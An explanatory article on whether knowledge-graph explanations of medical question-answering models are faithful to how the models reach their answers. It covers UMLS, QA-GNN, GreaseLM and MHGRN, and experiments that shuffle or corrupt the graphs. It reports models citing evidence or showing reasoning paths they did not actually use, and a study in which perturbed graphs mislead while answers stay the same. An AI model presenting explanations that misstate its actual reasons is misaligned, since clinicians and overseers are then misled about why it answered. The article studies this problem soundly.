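# Are knowledge-graph explanations of AI medical answers checkable or only plausible?

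## Medical knowledge graphs, explanations, and two ways to check them

Medical question answering is the task of having a computer answer questions about disease, diagnosis and treatment. Researchers mostly study it with examination questions, because those have an answer key. MedQA, a standard benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations, and a typical question describes a patient in a little over a hundred words before listing the options. PubMedQA, another benchmark, contains questions about biomedical research that are answered yes, no or maybe. The usual tool for the task is a language model, whose medical knowledge is stored in a very large set of numerical weights. Nobody can read those weights to find the fact behind an answer. A knowledge graph stores medical facts outside the model in a form that people can read, and a system that uses one can show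 some of those facts next to its answer as an explanation.

In an invented case, a 71-year-old man has taken warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, for several years without trouble. His doctor prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common combination antibiotic, for a urinary infection. Six days later he passes black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut, and his INR, a blood test result that rises as clotting slows, has reached 7. The usual target for such a patient is 2 to 3. What most likely caused the bleeding? The options are an interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic, a low platelet count caused by the antibiotic, liver failure, and missed doses of warfarin.

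The interaction is the right answer. Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so warfarin builds up in the blood. The system picks that option and displays a chain of three facts: sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, CYP2C9 metabolises warfarin, and warfarin can cause haemorrhage. All three are true, but the display does not show whether they influenced the system's choice.

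### From the question to the graph

Each of those three facts is a triple, made up of a concept, a relation and a second concept. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026), a survey of medical knowledge graphs, gives "Drug – interacts with – Drug" as a typical pattern. Triples join into a path when the concept that ends one begins another.

The usual source of medical triples is the Unified Medical Language System, or UMLS, which the US National Library of Medicine first released in 1990. It links medical vocabularies that were developed separately, such as SNOMED CT (terms for clinical records), ICD-10-CM (diagnosis codes) and RxNorm (drug names). *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025AB release has 3.49 million concepts, with 17.39 million names, from 190 vocabularies in 29 languages.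 A concept is a unit of meaning, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are two names for one concept. The relations have 1,037 different labels, kept from the source vocabularies. For example, "has finding site" links a condition to a part of the body. The library built UMLS to help computers reconcile medical language, and much of it concerns names and classification rather than what happens when a patient takes two drugs together.

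DrugBank, a database of individual drugs, is more relevant to that last question. It lists their names and dosages, the proteins they act on, the enzymes that break them down and their known interactions with other drugs. Some graphs merge several such resources. PharmKG, one of the graphs in the survey by Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues, combines DrugBank with databases of genes, diseases and side effects. PrimeKG joins 20 sources into a graph of more than 129,000 concepts and 4 million connections.

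Systems give a model only a subgraph, the part of the graph that bears on the question. To find it, the software first identifies the concepts that the question mentions, a step called entity linking. "Warfarin" is easy to link, but "black stools" is harder because it should lead to the concept for blood in the stool. An answer option of two or three words may also give the software too little context to choose among several candidate concepts. In the most common method, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, the software then follows relations outward from the linked concepts for up to two steps and keeps whatever lies on a path between two of them. The question in our example never mentions the enzyme CYP2C9, but the subgraph includes it because it lies between the antibiotic and warfarin. Several systems then prune the subgraph to 200 concepts. If linking fails, no later step can recover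 the missing fact, so an explanation can be incomplete before the model has computed anything.

### Three routes into a language model

The simplest way to give a language model the subgraph is to write it out as text. The system turns triples into sentences or lists and puts them in the prompt next to the question. The result is a prompted model. DR.KNOWS, a diagnostic system in the survey by Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues, reads part of a clinical note, retrieves UMLS paths that match it, ranks them and inserts the best into the prompt. A reader can inspect every inserted fact but can't tell which of them, if any, affected the answer.

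A graph neural network instead processes the subgraph directly as a graph. It represents each concept as a list of numbers and updates that list using the lists of neighbouring concepts. After a few rounds, the list for "warfarin" contains some information about CYP2C9 and the antibiotic connected to it. A fused model combines these lists with a language model's representation of the question to score each answer option. QA-GNN is a fused model that later researchers often use as a baseline.

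Developers can also train a model on the graph's triples. The model then answers without consulting the graph. The knowledge is stored in its weights with everything else it learned, and does not update when UMLS is corrected. The model retrieves no path when it answers, so there is none to display. A system could look one up afterwards, but that path would be a reference, with no record linking it to the computation that produced the answer.

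Among the systems Zeng and colleagues could classify, 5 put UMLS content in the prompt, 9 kept it as a graph and 7 used it for training. Papers tend to describe all three approaches as "injecting" UMLS, but an outsider can inspect very different things in each.

### What the user sees

The on-screen explanation takes one of three forms. A highlighted path looks like a short argument and consists of a few concepts and relations selected from the subgraph, such as the three warfarin triples.

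An attention map shows a network's internal attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to a weighted sum. It can display them as shading over words or as thicker and thinner lines between concepts. Highlighted paths can also come from attention. Aglionby and Teufel (2022) point out in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering* that, in QA-GNN and a related model called MHGRN, the software uses attention values to pick which connections to display. A path that looks like a chain of reasoning may therefore just show the connections with the largest weights.

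The third form is prose, in which a language model writes out why the answer is right, perhaps citing the triples. The writer may be the model that chose the answer, or a separate model describing another method's output. Prose can express things the other forms can't, for example that an INR of 7 makes an interaction more likely than a platelet problem. But a model can write this even if the INR had no effect on the choice of answer.

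### Plausible, faithful, supported, checkable

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most later work on this subject starts from that distinction. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce convincing ones, with no guarantee that they describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation beside it shows how the model reached that prediction.

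Reading an explanation closely can help assess whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness by eye would not need the explanation. They also rule out the seemingly more objective test of whether users make better decisions when they see the explanation. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model computed.

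In medicine, an explanation also needs to be supported, meaning that it agrees with medical evidence, whether or not the model used that evidence. The warfarin path is supported. A faithful explanation can be unsupported, because if a model relied on a false triple, an accurate report of its reasoning will include that triple.

An explanation is checkable if someone other than the system can run a test that could show it to be wrong. There are two such tests. A clinician can check whether the path is supported by comparing it with a drug reference and the patient's chart. To check whether it is faithful, someone has to delete the triple about CYP2C9, or replace the whole subgraph with one from another question, and see whether the answer changes. This second test requires access to the system and usually many questions, so in practice a developer or an auditor has to run it.

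An intervention can leave doubt about whether the model used a triple. If the answer stays the same after the triple is deleted, the triple was not necessary, but the model may have used it while it was there and relied on the same fact in its weights once it was gone. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem for a related reason. Nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the result can depend on the test, the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against a plain yes-or-no judgment of faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model and is bound to misdescribe it for some inputs. They considered it more useful to ask how often and where this happens.

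### The other meaning of "faithfulness"

Many medical papers report a faithfulness score that measures something else. The usage comes largely from work on systems that retrieve documents before they answer. *Ragas* (2023), a widely used method for scoring such systems, calls an answer faithful if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved text. Aguzzi, Magnini and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Enhanced Open SLMs for Hypertension Management Chatbots*, give the formula:

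$$\text{Faithfulness score} = \frac{\text{number of claims that the retrieved context supports}}{\text{total number of claims in the response}}$$

A language model counts the claims that match. Suppose the warfarin system writes a three-claim explanation and each claim matches a retrieved triple. The score is 3/3, the maximum of 1. It would be 1 even if the system had chosen its answer without using the triples. It would also be 1 if the graph wrongly recorded that sulfamethoxazole *induces* CYP2C9, which would speed up the breakdown of warfarin, and the explanation repeated the mistake. Aguzzi and colleagues acknowledge this second limit. Their score does not measure agreement with medical guidelines or with clinicians' answers, so they add another, "medical faithfulness", for which a language model rates accuracy, safety and completeness from 1 to 5.

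Other medical papers measure faithfulness against still other standards. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, use "faithfulness" for a 1-to-5 rating of how well a response matches a reference answer. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) uses it for whether the model's explanations stay true to the input text, and reports rates of 91% to 96%. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) concerns a fact-checker whose explanations should be faithful "to medical consensus", which is close to what "supported" means here.

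All of these scores compare one piece of text with another or with expert opinion. They are useful, though "groundedness" would be a better name for the most common one. But a rate of 96% in this sense is not evidence of what produced the answer. Medical papers don't all use "faithful" this way. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's meaning, so readers have to check each paper's methods section.

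### A true or false path, used or unused

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. For example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that names Berlin. It answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The output would be the same whether the model read the answer there or already had it from training and attached the citation because the document happened to match. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization.

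The warfarin path can likewise be true or false, and used or unused, in any combination. In the false versions, the graph contains the error above, with "induces" in place of "inhibits".

| The path | The model | What the clinician can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Used it | The facts hold and fit the patient | That the answer depended on them |
| True | Did not use it | The facts hold and fit the patient | That the answer came from somewhere else |
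| False | Used it | The error, with a drug reference to hand | That the answer rests on the error |
| False | Did not use it | The error, with a drug reference to hand | That the answer has another basis, possibly a sound one |

The clinician can use her knowledge to tell which paths are true, but not which ones the system used. If a path is false, she knows that the system has not justified its answer. That alone doesn't tell her whether to reject the answer, which is correct in this case because the interaction did cause the man's bleeding.

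A true path that the model did not use is harder to deal with, because the path and the answer are both correct for this patient. Suppose the model has learned to answer "interaction" whenever warfarin and this antibiotic appear together with bleeding. Another man arrives on the same two drugs, also bleeding, with an INR of 2.4 and almost no platelets. The antibiotic can also lower platelets, and here the low platelet count is the better answer. The model answers "interaction" again and displays the same three triples, which are still true. A careful clinician will catch the mistake from the blood results if she checks the path against the patient as well as the textbook. The path does not show that the model ignores the INR, but an intervention that changed the INR in the question and checked whether the answer changed would have shown it.

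Language models sometimes cite evidence they did not use. Wallat and colleagues found this post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the approach with an added control and found a lower rate, about one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. Both experiments concern documents, so neither figure transfers to graph paths. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) studied clinical answers, though it did not study graphs either. Only 19.2% of the symptoms that language models cited to explain their answers drove those answers. The rate was highest for anatomical concepts, at 31.8%.

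### Where people disagree

Without a graph, the facts behind a language model's answer are in its weights, where nobody can look them up, date them or correct them. A graph triple links definite concepts by a named relation, so a doctor can dispute it. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues hold that graphs supply explicit structure that makes language models easier to explain, and they describe DR.KNOWS as supporting "more informed and explainable diagnostic decisions". The claim is plainly right for some systems. SeDan, also in their survey, answers queries by rewriting them according to explicit rules over medical hierarchies, so the recorded steps are how it reached the answer. The claim is weaker for DR.KNOWS, because the graph supplies paths and a language model then writes the diagnosis, so a doctor who inspects a path is inspecting an input to that model.

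Aglionby and Teufel take the opposing view of fused models, which use both the text and the graph to choose an answer but whose explanations come from the graph part alone. The explanation always omits what the text part contributed, so it may reveal little about how the model chose its answer if the text part had most of the influence. They tested two models on commonsense questions, not medical ones, and found no significant loss of accuracy when each question received another question's subgraph. Aglionby and Teufel treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and propose changes to the architecture that increase it but substantially reduce accuracy. They hold that plausibility has value only once an explanation is faithful.

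Others doubt that a clinician needs an account of the model's internals. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to this. Suppose a computer reports that a maze has a route to the exit. The user must trust it blindly or solve the maze herself, unless it also shows the route, which she can trace in seconds without knowing how the computer found it. Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In the 5 where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation brought no clear benefit of this kind. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves with their theory in mind, so the pattern is suggestive but not a test of the theory.

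A graph path only partly resembles the route through the maze. A traced route proves that the maze has a solution, but the warfarin path proves only that the interaction exists. To establish that the interaction caused this bleeding, the clinician still needs the INR and the platelet count. A bad path is inconclusive in both settings, since a route that runs through a wall does not show that the maze has no exit. Fok and Weld list medical applications among the tasks where the usual explanations do not allow verification, though they mostly mean explanations that list influential features.

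US regulation leans towards verification. The law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation of them. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the fourth criterion is that the software should enable health professionals to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. "Basis" could mean the medical grounds for the recommendation or the model's actual reasons, but clinicians can review only the medical grounds on their own.

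Some of this disagreement is about who the explanation is for. Fok and Weld confine their argument to a person deciding a single case, and they allow that a faithful explanation may help with debugging or with predicting how a model will do on new cases. Aglionby and Teufel write with the developer in mind. A hospital choosing a system is closer to the developer's position, since it has to consider future patients. The views conflict when an explanation shows a path through the graph that is true but that the model did not use. For Fok and Weld, such a path is a good explanation if it helps the clinician confirm the answer, whereas for Jacovi and Goldberg it misleads her as soon as she takes it for the system's actual reason.

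## Where the answer is computed when a language model and a graph are joined

A path can be the reason for an answer only if the facts on it affected the score the model gave that answer, so the scoring formula is the place to start with a fused model. QA-GNN (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) is a useful example because its developers ran it on MedQA as well as on everyday questions. They built the medical graph from DrugBank and the Disease Database, which is one part of UMLS. The graph has 9,958 concepts and 44,561 connections, a small fraction of UMLS.

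### QA-GNN, step by step

QA-GNN scores each answer option separately, so the warfarin question takes four runs. In one run, the software joins the question $q$ and the option $a$ ("an interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic") into a single text. A text encoder, which is a language model that reads text but doesn't write any, turns this into a vector, a list of numbers:

$$z^{\text{LM}} = f_{\text{enc}}([q; a])$$

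For MedQA the encoder is SapBERT, a model whose training taught it to tell biomedical concepts apart.

The software then retrieves a subgraph in the usual way. To prune the result, it adds each concept's name $v$ to the text and has a language model compute how probable that name is there:

$$\rho_v = f_{\text{head}}(f_{\text{enc}}([q; a; v]))$$

The 200 highest-scoring concepts stay, so a language model influences which facts the graph network processes. If the subgraph is large and CYP2C9 scores low, the enzyme drops out and no path can run through it.

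QA-GNN now adds an extra node to the subgraph, the context node, which stands for the question and option together. It has a connection to every concept that either of them mentions, and its starting vector is $z^{\text{LM}}$. Each medical concept starts with a vector that SapBERT computes from its name. The graph network updates all the nodes five times with this rule:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = f_n\Big(\sum_{s} \alpha_{st}\, m_{st}\Big) + h_t^{(\ell)}$$

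Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of node $t$ after $\ell$ rounds. The sum runs over the node's neighbours $s$ and the node itself. The message $m_{st}$ from each neighbour depends on that neighbour's current vector and on the kind of relation between the two nodes, so "inhibits" and "interacts with" can produce different messages. The attention weight $\alpha_{st}$ scales the message, and $f_n$ is a small network that processes the total. "Warfarin" and "sulfamethoxazole" are neighbours of the context node, so information from the text reaches them in the first round, and some of it reaches CYP2C9 through them in the second.

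After the last round, the software pools the concept vectors into a single vector $g$ and reads off the context node's final vector, $z^{\text{GNN}}$. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), another small network, turns three vectors into the option's score:

$$p(a \mid q) \propto \exp\big(\text{MLP}(z^{\text{LM}}, z^{\text{GNN}}, g)\big)$$

The model answers with the highest-scoring option. The vector $z^{\text{LM}}$ comes from the text encoder without passing through the graph, while a displayed path comes only from the message passing that produces $z^{\text{GNN}}$ and $g$. Training doesn't correct for this difference, because it adjusts the text encoder and the graph network together and rewards a high score for the right option, whichever vectors produced that score.

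### Mixing at every layer in GreaseLM

In QA-GNN, the text encoder has finished its work before the graph network starts, and everything the graph network learns about the question's wording comes from one vector and the relevance scores. Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *GREASELM*, considered this too restrictive and designed a model in which the two exchange information repeatedly. Their MedQA version has nine layers that process only text, followed by three mixed layers. Each mixed layer updates the text, updates the graph, and then makes an exchange through one special position in the text (the interaction token) and one special node in the graph (the interaction node). A small network takes the vectors of both and returns a new version of each:

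$$[h_{\text{int}}; e_{\text{int}}] = \text{MInt}([\tilde{h}_{\text{int}}; \tilde{e}_{\text{int}}])$$

In the next layer, information from the graph can reach every word in the question through the interaction token, and information from the text can reach the linked concepts through the interaction node. The final score has the same form as in QA-GNN, $\text{MLP}(h_{\text{int}}, e_{\text{int}}, g)$, but $h_{\text{int}}$ is no longer a pure text vector, so all three vectors now combine information from the text and the graph.

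About 5% of MedQA questions yield no concepts. For these questions, GreaseLM replaces the subgraph with a dummy node filled with zeros and answers from the text alone, without any medical facts from the graph.

### What an explanation from the graph leaves out

Aglionby and Teufel object to graph explanations because of this structure. An explanation taken from the graph part omits whatever the text encoder contributed to the choice. They think a pretrained text encoder must contribute something, because such encoders answer many questions reasonably well without a graph. This holds weakly in medicine, where SapBERT alone gets 37.2% of MedQA questions right and guessing would get 25%.

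In a fused model, some of the reasoning may happen in the text encoder rather than the graph. Aglionby and Teufel accept that some text information has to enter the graph part to represent the question. But they also found that, before any training on the task, the vectors from their encoder supported accuracy only just above chance. Training on the answer key changes that, and the text encoder in a fused model is trained along with everything else, so its vector can then contain a good part of the answer as well as the question.

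The architecture guarantees that a path from the graph is an incomplete explanation of the answer, but it doesn't determine how much the path leaves out. All explanations leave something out, and an incomplete path can still be relevant. A screen that labelled the three warfarin triples "related facts from the graph" would not misdescribe the model. Labelling them "why the system chose this answer" might, depending on how much the text encoder contributed.

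### An example with added scores

Suppose that the text part and the graph part each give every option a score, and that the model adds the two. This simplifies QA-GNN, whose final network can combine its vectors in more complicated ways, so its score has no unique division into a text share and a graph share. Some other models do add the two scores, including Graph Soft Counter, from *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The numbers here are invented for the case of the 71-year-old man with an INR of 7.

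| Option | Text score | Graph score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Low platelet count | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Liver failure | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Missed doses | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Liver failure has the highest graph score, perhaps because the graph has many connections between liver disease and bleeding. But the text scores put the interaction 2.1 points ahead of liver failure, and the graph scores only cut that lead to 1.4, so the model answers "interaction".

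The software then displays the connections with the largest attention weights in the winning option's subgraph, which are the three warfarin triples. The weights around a node always add up to 1, so some connections will have the largest weights whether or not the graph helped the option win. The software therefore displays a path beside the answer even though the graph scores made that answer less secure.

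If the graph scores stay the same but a different text encoder scores the options 1.6, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.1, in the same order, the totals become 2.4, 2.2, 1.7 and 0.3. The interaction still has the highest total, and the clinician sees the same answer and path as before. This time, however, the graph scores changed the answer, because the text scores alone would have given "low platelet count". Deleting the graph scores would reveal the difference between the two models, since only the first would still answer "interaction".

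### Text as content and text as weights

The direct line from the text encoder to the final score could be cut by deleting the text column in the additive example, or by removing $z^{\text{LM}}$ from the last formula in QA-GNN. In QA-GNN, the text encoder would still affect the score, because the context node has already put text information into the graph. Suppose the text encoder infers from the INR of 7 that the interaction is the likely cause. It can pass that result to the context node, which passes it on to "warfarin" and "sulfamethoxazole". The pooled vector $g$ then raises the interaction's score because of information that no triple contains, while the displayed path still consists of ordinary drug facts. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that QA-GNN's text encoder also needs to be frozen, meaning that its weights don't change during training, so that it has little of the answer to pass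 on.

GreaseLM is even harder to separate, because the language model and the graph exchange information in both directions in every mixed layer, so there is no single connection to cut. Aglionby and Teufel name GreaseLM as a case where closer integration would harm faithfulness, though they did not test it.

MHGRN, an earlier fused model, uses the text differently inside the graph. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, designed it to pass messages along whole paths instead of from neighbour to neighbour. In simplified notation, a concept $i$ receives

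$$z_i = \sum_{\text{paths } j \to i} \alpha(\text{path} \mid s)\; W_{\text{path}}\; x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of the concept at the start of the path, $W_{\text{path}}$ depends on the relations along it, and $s$ is the text vector. The text appears only in the weights $\alpha$. It can make the path from the antibiotic through CYP2C9 to warfarin count for more or less, but it can't add content of its own to the message. Whatever the text encoder does inside the graph then shows up as a preference for some paths over others, and a display of paths can report that preference.

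In its original form, MHGRN still lets the text affect the answer without going through the graph, since its final score is $\text{MLP}(s \oplus g)$, the text vector and the graph vector joined end to end. Aglionby and Teufel's case for MHGRN depends on removing $s$ from that formula. They add that any reasoning the text encoder does could then appear in a graph explanation, which seems slightly too strong. If the encoder puts nearly all the weight on the CYP2C9 path because of the INR, the explanation will correctly show that the path mattered, but not that the INR was the reason.

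A more faithful path may also look less convincing. The Cambridge thesis *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering* (2025) compared faithful explanations from two models with explanations people built for school-level science questions. The models relied on different facts from the ones people chose, with an average distance of 0.81 between the graphs, where 0 means identical.

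### How much the graph contributes

Comparing accuracy with and without the graph gives a rough first indication of how much the answers depend on it. On MedQA, QA-GNN reaches 38.0% and GreaseLM 38.5%, against 37.2% for SapBERT alone. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GreaseLM, discourage clinical use, "particularly at these performance levels". The graph may have affected more than one answer in a hundred, even though accuracy rose by only about one point. It could have corrected many answers and made nearly as many others wrong, or the fused model could have come to rely on the graph for questions that SapBERT answers without one.

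Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, measured the contribution more directly. They detached the text encoder from a trained model and counted how often the remaining graph part chose the same answer as the full model:

$$F = \frac{\text{number of questions on which both choose the same option}}{\text{total number of questions}}$$

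Neither of the two benchmarks is medical. CommonsenseQA has five-option questions about everyday life, so two systems guessing at random would agree on about 20% of them. OpenBookQA has four-option questions about elementary science, so chance agreement is 25%.

| Model | Agreement on CommonsenseQA | Agreement on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| GreaseLM | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| MHGRN | 51.0% | 73.0% |

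All these figures are above chance, so the graph part carries some information about the full model's answer. But on CommonsenseQA, the graph part of QA-GNN or GreaseLM would have chosen a different option from the full model on most questions, as the graph scores did in the example. MHGRN has the highest agreement on both benchmarks, which fits the argument about weights. GreaseLM's figures fit less well, because it mixes text and graph more closely than QA-GNN but its agreement is no lower.

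The measure probably understates the graph's role. Zhai and Zubiaga did not retrain the models after detaching the text, so the graph part lacked input it had been trained with, including most of the question's content. Its choice without the text may differ from what it contributed inside the full model. Agreement also does not prove faithfulness, since two parts can reach the same option for different reasons. Zhai and Zubiaga also describe a retraining method that raises agreement above 95%.

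Even when the graph contributes to an answer, a path may misdescribe how it does so. Wang and colleagues pruned QA-GNN and two similar models during training to see which components they could remove without losing accuracy on CommonsenseQA. They could remove the concepts' starting vectors, but in QA-GNN the part that encodes relation and node types was hard to remove. This led them to build Graph Soft Counter, whose graph part has no information about what any concept is. It gives each connection a number between 0 and 1 according to its type and adds these numbers across the subgraph. It beat the earlier graph networks on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA with less than 1% of their trainable parameters.

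Such a counter would give the warfarin subgraph the same score as a subgraph about two other drugs and another enzyme with the same pattern of connections. The names in the displayed path would have affected which subgraph was retrieved but not how it was scored. Pruning shows what a model can do without, but the unpruned model may still have used the parts that were removed. Wang and colleagues also tested no medical questions, where relations are more specific. Even so, their result leaves open the possibility that a graph network could affect the answer without following the displayed chain of facts.

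Prompted models have no separate graph network, but they too can answer without relying on the graph. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a three-level score for whether each answer comes fully from the graph, partly from it, or entirely from the language model's memory.

### The case that QA-GNN reasons over structure

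Yasunaga and colleagues believe that the graph gives their model a structure for reasoning. To support this, they ran a pilot study in which they trained QA-GNN to answer logical queries over a general-purpose graph, such as "Who are the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup?" The right answer was among its top three 40% of the time, against 15% for a language model alone. So the architecture can learn to use a graph for queries with several conditions. It is less certain that it does so on examination questions, because their text often gives it another way to reach the answer.

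Their main evidence on negation compares QA-GNN with earlier fused models and with RoBERTa, the text encoder that all of them share, on the CommonsenseQA test questions that contain words such as "no" or "not".

| Model | All questions | Questions with negation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 68.7% | 54.2% |
| MHGRN | 71.1% | 54.8% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| QA-GNN, context node disconnected from the graph | 71.5% | 55.1% |

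QA-GNN improves on RoBERTa by 4.6 points on questions with negation, about the same as its overall gain of 4.7. MHGRN also improves on RoBERTa overall, but hardly at all on negation. Removing the connections between QA-GNN's context node and the concepts eliminates most of its negation gain, from which Yasunaga and colleagues infer that the exchange between text and graph helps. They also tested the models on edited questions. When asked what a round brush is an example of if it is *not* used for hair, QA-GNN answers "art supply", and it switches to "hair brush" when the "not" is deleted. RoBERTa answers "hair brush" both times. QA-GNN failed on a question with a double negation.

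This is reasonable evidence that the joint message passing is useful, but it doesn't show whether the facts in the graph are responsible. Disconnecting the context node also removes five rounds of extra processing of the question, and the gain could come from that. A better test would keep the connections and change the facts. Aglionby and Teufel did this by swapping subgraphs, which did not significantly reduce accuracy, but they did not report negated questions separately. The size of the advantage on negation is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues compared the models on the 83 negated questions in the CommonsenseQA development set, where QA-GNN scored 66.2% and RoBERTa 63.8%, a difference of about two questions. GreaseLM scored 69.9%.

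None of these tests of negation used medical questions, although case descriptions contain many negated findings. Suppose the warfarin question adds that the man has no history of liver disease. The graph connects liver failure with bleeding whether or not this patient has it, and the "no" is only in the text. To discount liver failure, the graph network has to get that information from the text encoder, through the same exchange that Yasunaga and colleagues credit for their gain on negation. The displayed path can't show this step because no triple in the graph records this man's liver history.

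## Experiments that replace, corrupt or remove the graph

The most direct way to learn whether a graph's facts affect a model's answers is to change the facts and compare the answers. Researchers first did this between 2020 and 2022, using everyday questions from CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA and ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge with triples such as (child, at location, classroom). The language models in those experiments are small by today's standards, but the results still matter for medicine because QA-GNN was one of the models tested.

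### Training with the wrong graph

Aglionby and Teufel argued that if the graph part of a model does most of the reasoning, large changes to its input should have a large effect on the model's behavior. To test this, they shuffled the subgraphs so that each question came with one retrieved for a different question. For example, a question about storing milk might come with facts about tennis. They trained each model ten times with the right subgraphs and ten times with the shuffled ones.

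On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN averaged 70.26% accuracy with the right graphs and 69.72% with shuffled graphs. MHGRN's accuracy dropped by a similarly small amount, and on OpenBookQA QA-GNN scored slightly higher with shuffled graphs. None of these differences was statistically significant. A model that depended heavily on its graph should have fallen to about chance, which is 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on OpenBookQA.

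Aglionby and Teufel repeated the comparison in two ablations, experiments that disable part of a model to see what it contributed. The first removed the text vector from the final scoring formula, and the second also froze the text encoder.

| Model | OpenBookQA, right graph | OpenBookQA, shuffled | CommonsenseQA, right graph | CommonsenseQA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 62.98% | 65.24% | 70.26% | 69.72% |
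| QA-GNN, text vector removed | 52.36% | 53.66% | 64.68% | 60.68% |
| QA-GNN, text encoder also frozen | 40.70% | 25.26% | 30.46% | 19.50% |
| MHGRN | 65.98% | 65.50% | 69.71% | 69.07% |
| MHGRN, text vector removed | 42.56% | 31.96% | 24.66% | 19.64% |
| MHGRN, text encoder also frozen | 41.04% | 36.00% | 24.45% | 19.76% |

With both changes in place, QA-GNN now depends on having the right graph, which raises its accuracy by 11 points on CommonsenseQA and 15 on OpenBookQA. But its accuracy with the right graph has fallen by 40 points on CommonsenseQA and 22 on OpenBookQA. This version should give the most faithful graph explanations, yet it answers fewer than a third of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly.

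Without the text vector, QA-GNN still gets 60.68% with useless graphs, because text leaks in through the context node, as its architecture would lead one to expect. Removing the vector is enough to cut off the text in MHGRN, and it leaves that model close to chance on CommonsenseQA even with the right graph. Aglionby and Teufel suspect that the subgraphs for that benchmark hold little useful information, since the same model gets 42.56% on OpenBookQA. The OpenBookQA averages are rough, though, because the ten runs had a standard deviation of 10 to 13 points in some of the ablated conditions.

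The models tested with shuffled graphs had also been trained on them, so their text encoders probably learned to answer without the graph. The result is therefore good evidence that QA-GNN and MHGRN can reach their usual accuracy without relevant facts, but weaker evidence that models trained with the right graphs don't use them. Aglionby and Teufel think much of the reasoning probably happens outside the graph in those models too, but they call their test a proxy and accept that it may sometimes lead to conclusions that are too strong or too weak.

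### Corrupting the graph after training

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) changed the graph only after training, unlike in the shuffling experiment. They trained each model with the real ConceptNet, froze all its weights, then altered every triple and ran the test questions. They used MHGRN and an older model that also combines paths, both with a smaller text encoder than the one in the shuffling experiment.

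Four of their alterations were simple. They swapped the relations of randomly chosen triples, replaced each relation with the least plausible one, reconnected each triple to an unrelated concept, or deleted all but ten triples in the whole graph. The fifth used reinforcement learning (training a program with rewards) to replace relations so that the triples made as little sense as possible while the model's answers stayed as accurate as possible. In one case, "print – antonym – handwritten" became "print – not desires – handwritten". An automatic score of the triples' plausibility, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.94 to about 0.3.

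These are the results for MHGRN. The first row is a text-only model.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.41% | 62.00% |
| Original | 57.21% | 68.00% |
| Relations swapped | 53.42% | 67.30% |
| Relations replaced with implausible ones | 52.22% | 67.60% |
| Triples reconnected | 52.22% | 67.00% |
| All but ten triples deleted | 51.00% | 67.60% |
| Relations replaced by the learned program | 55.52% | 67.70% |

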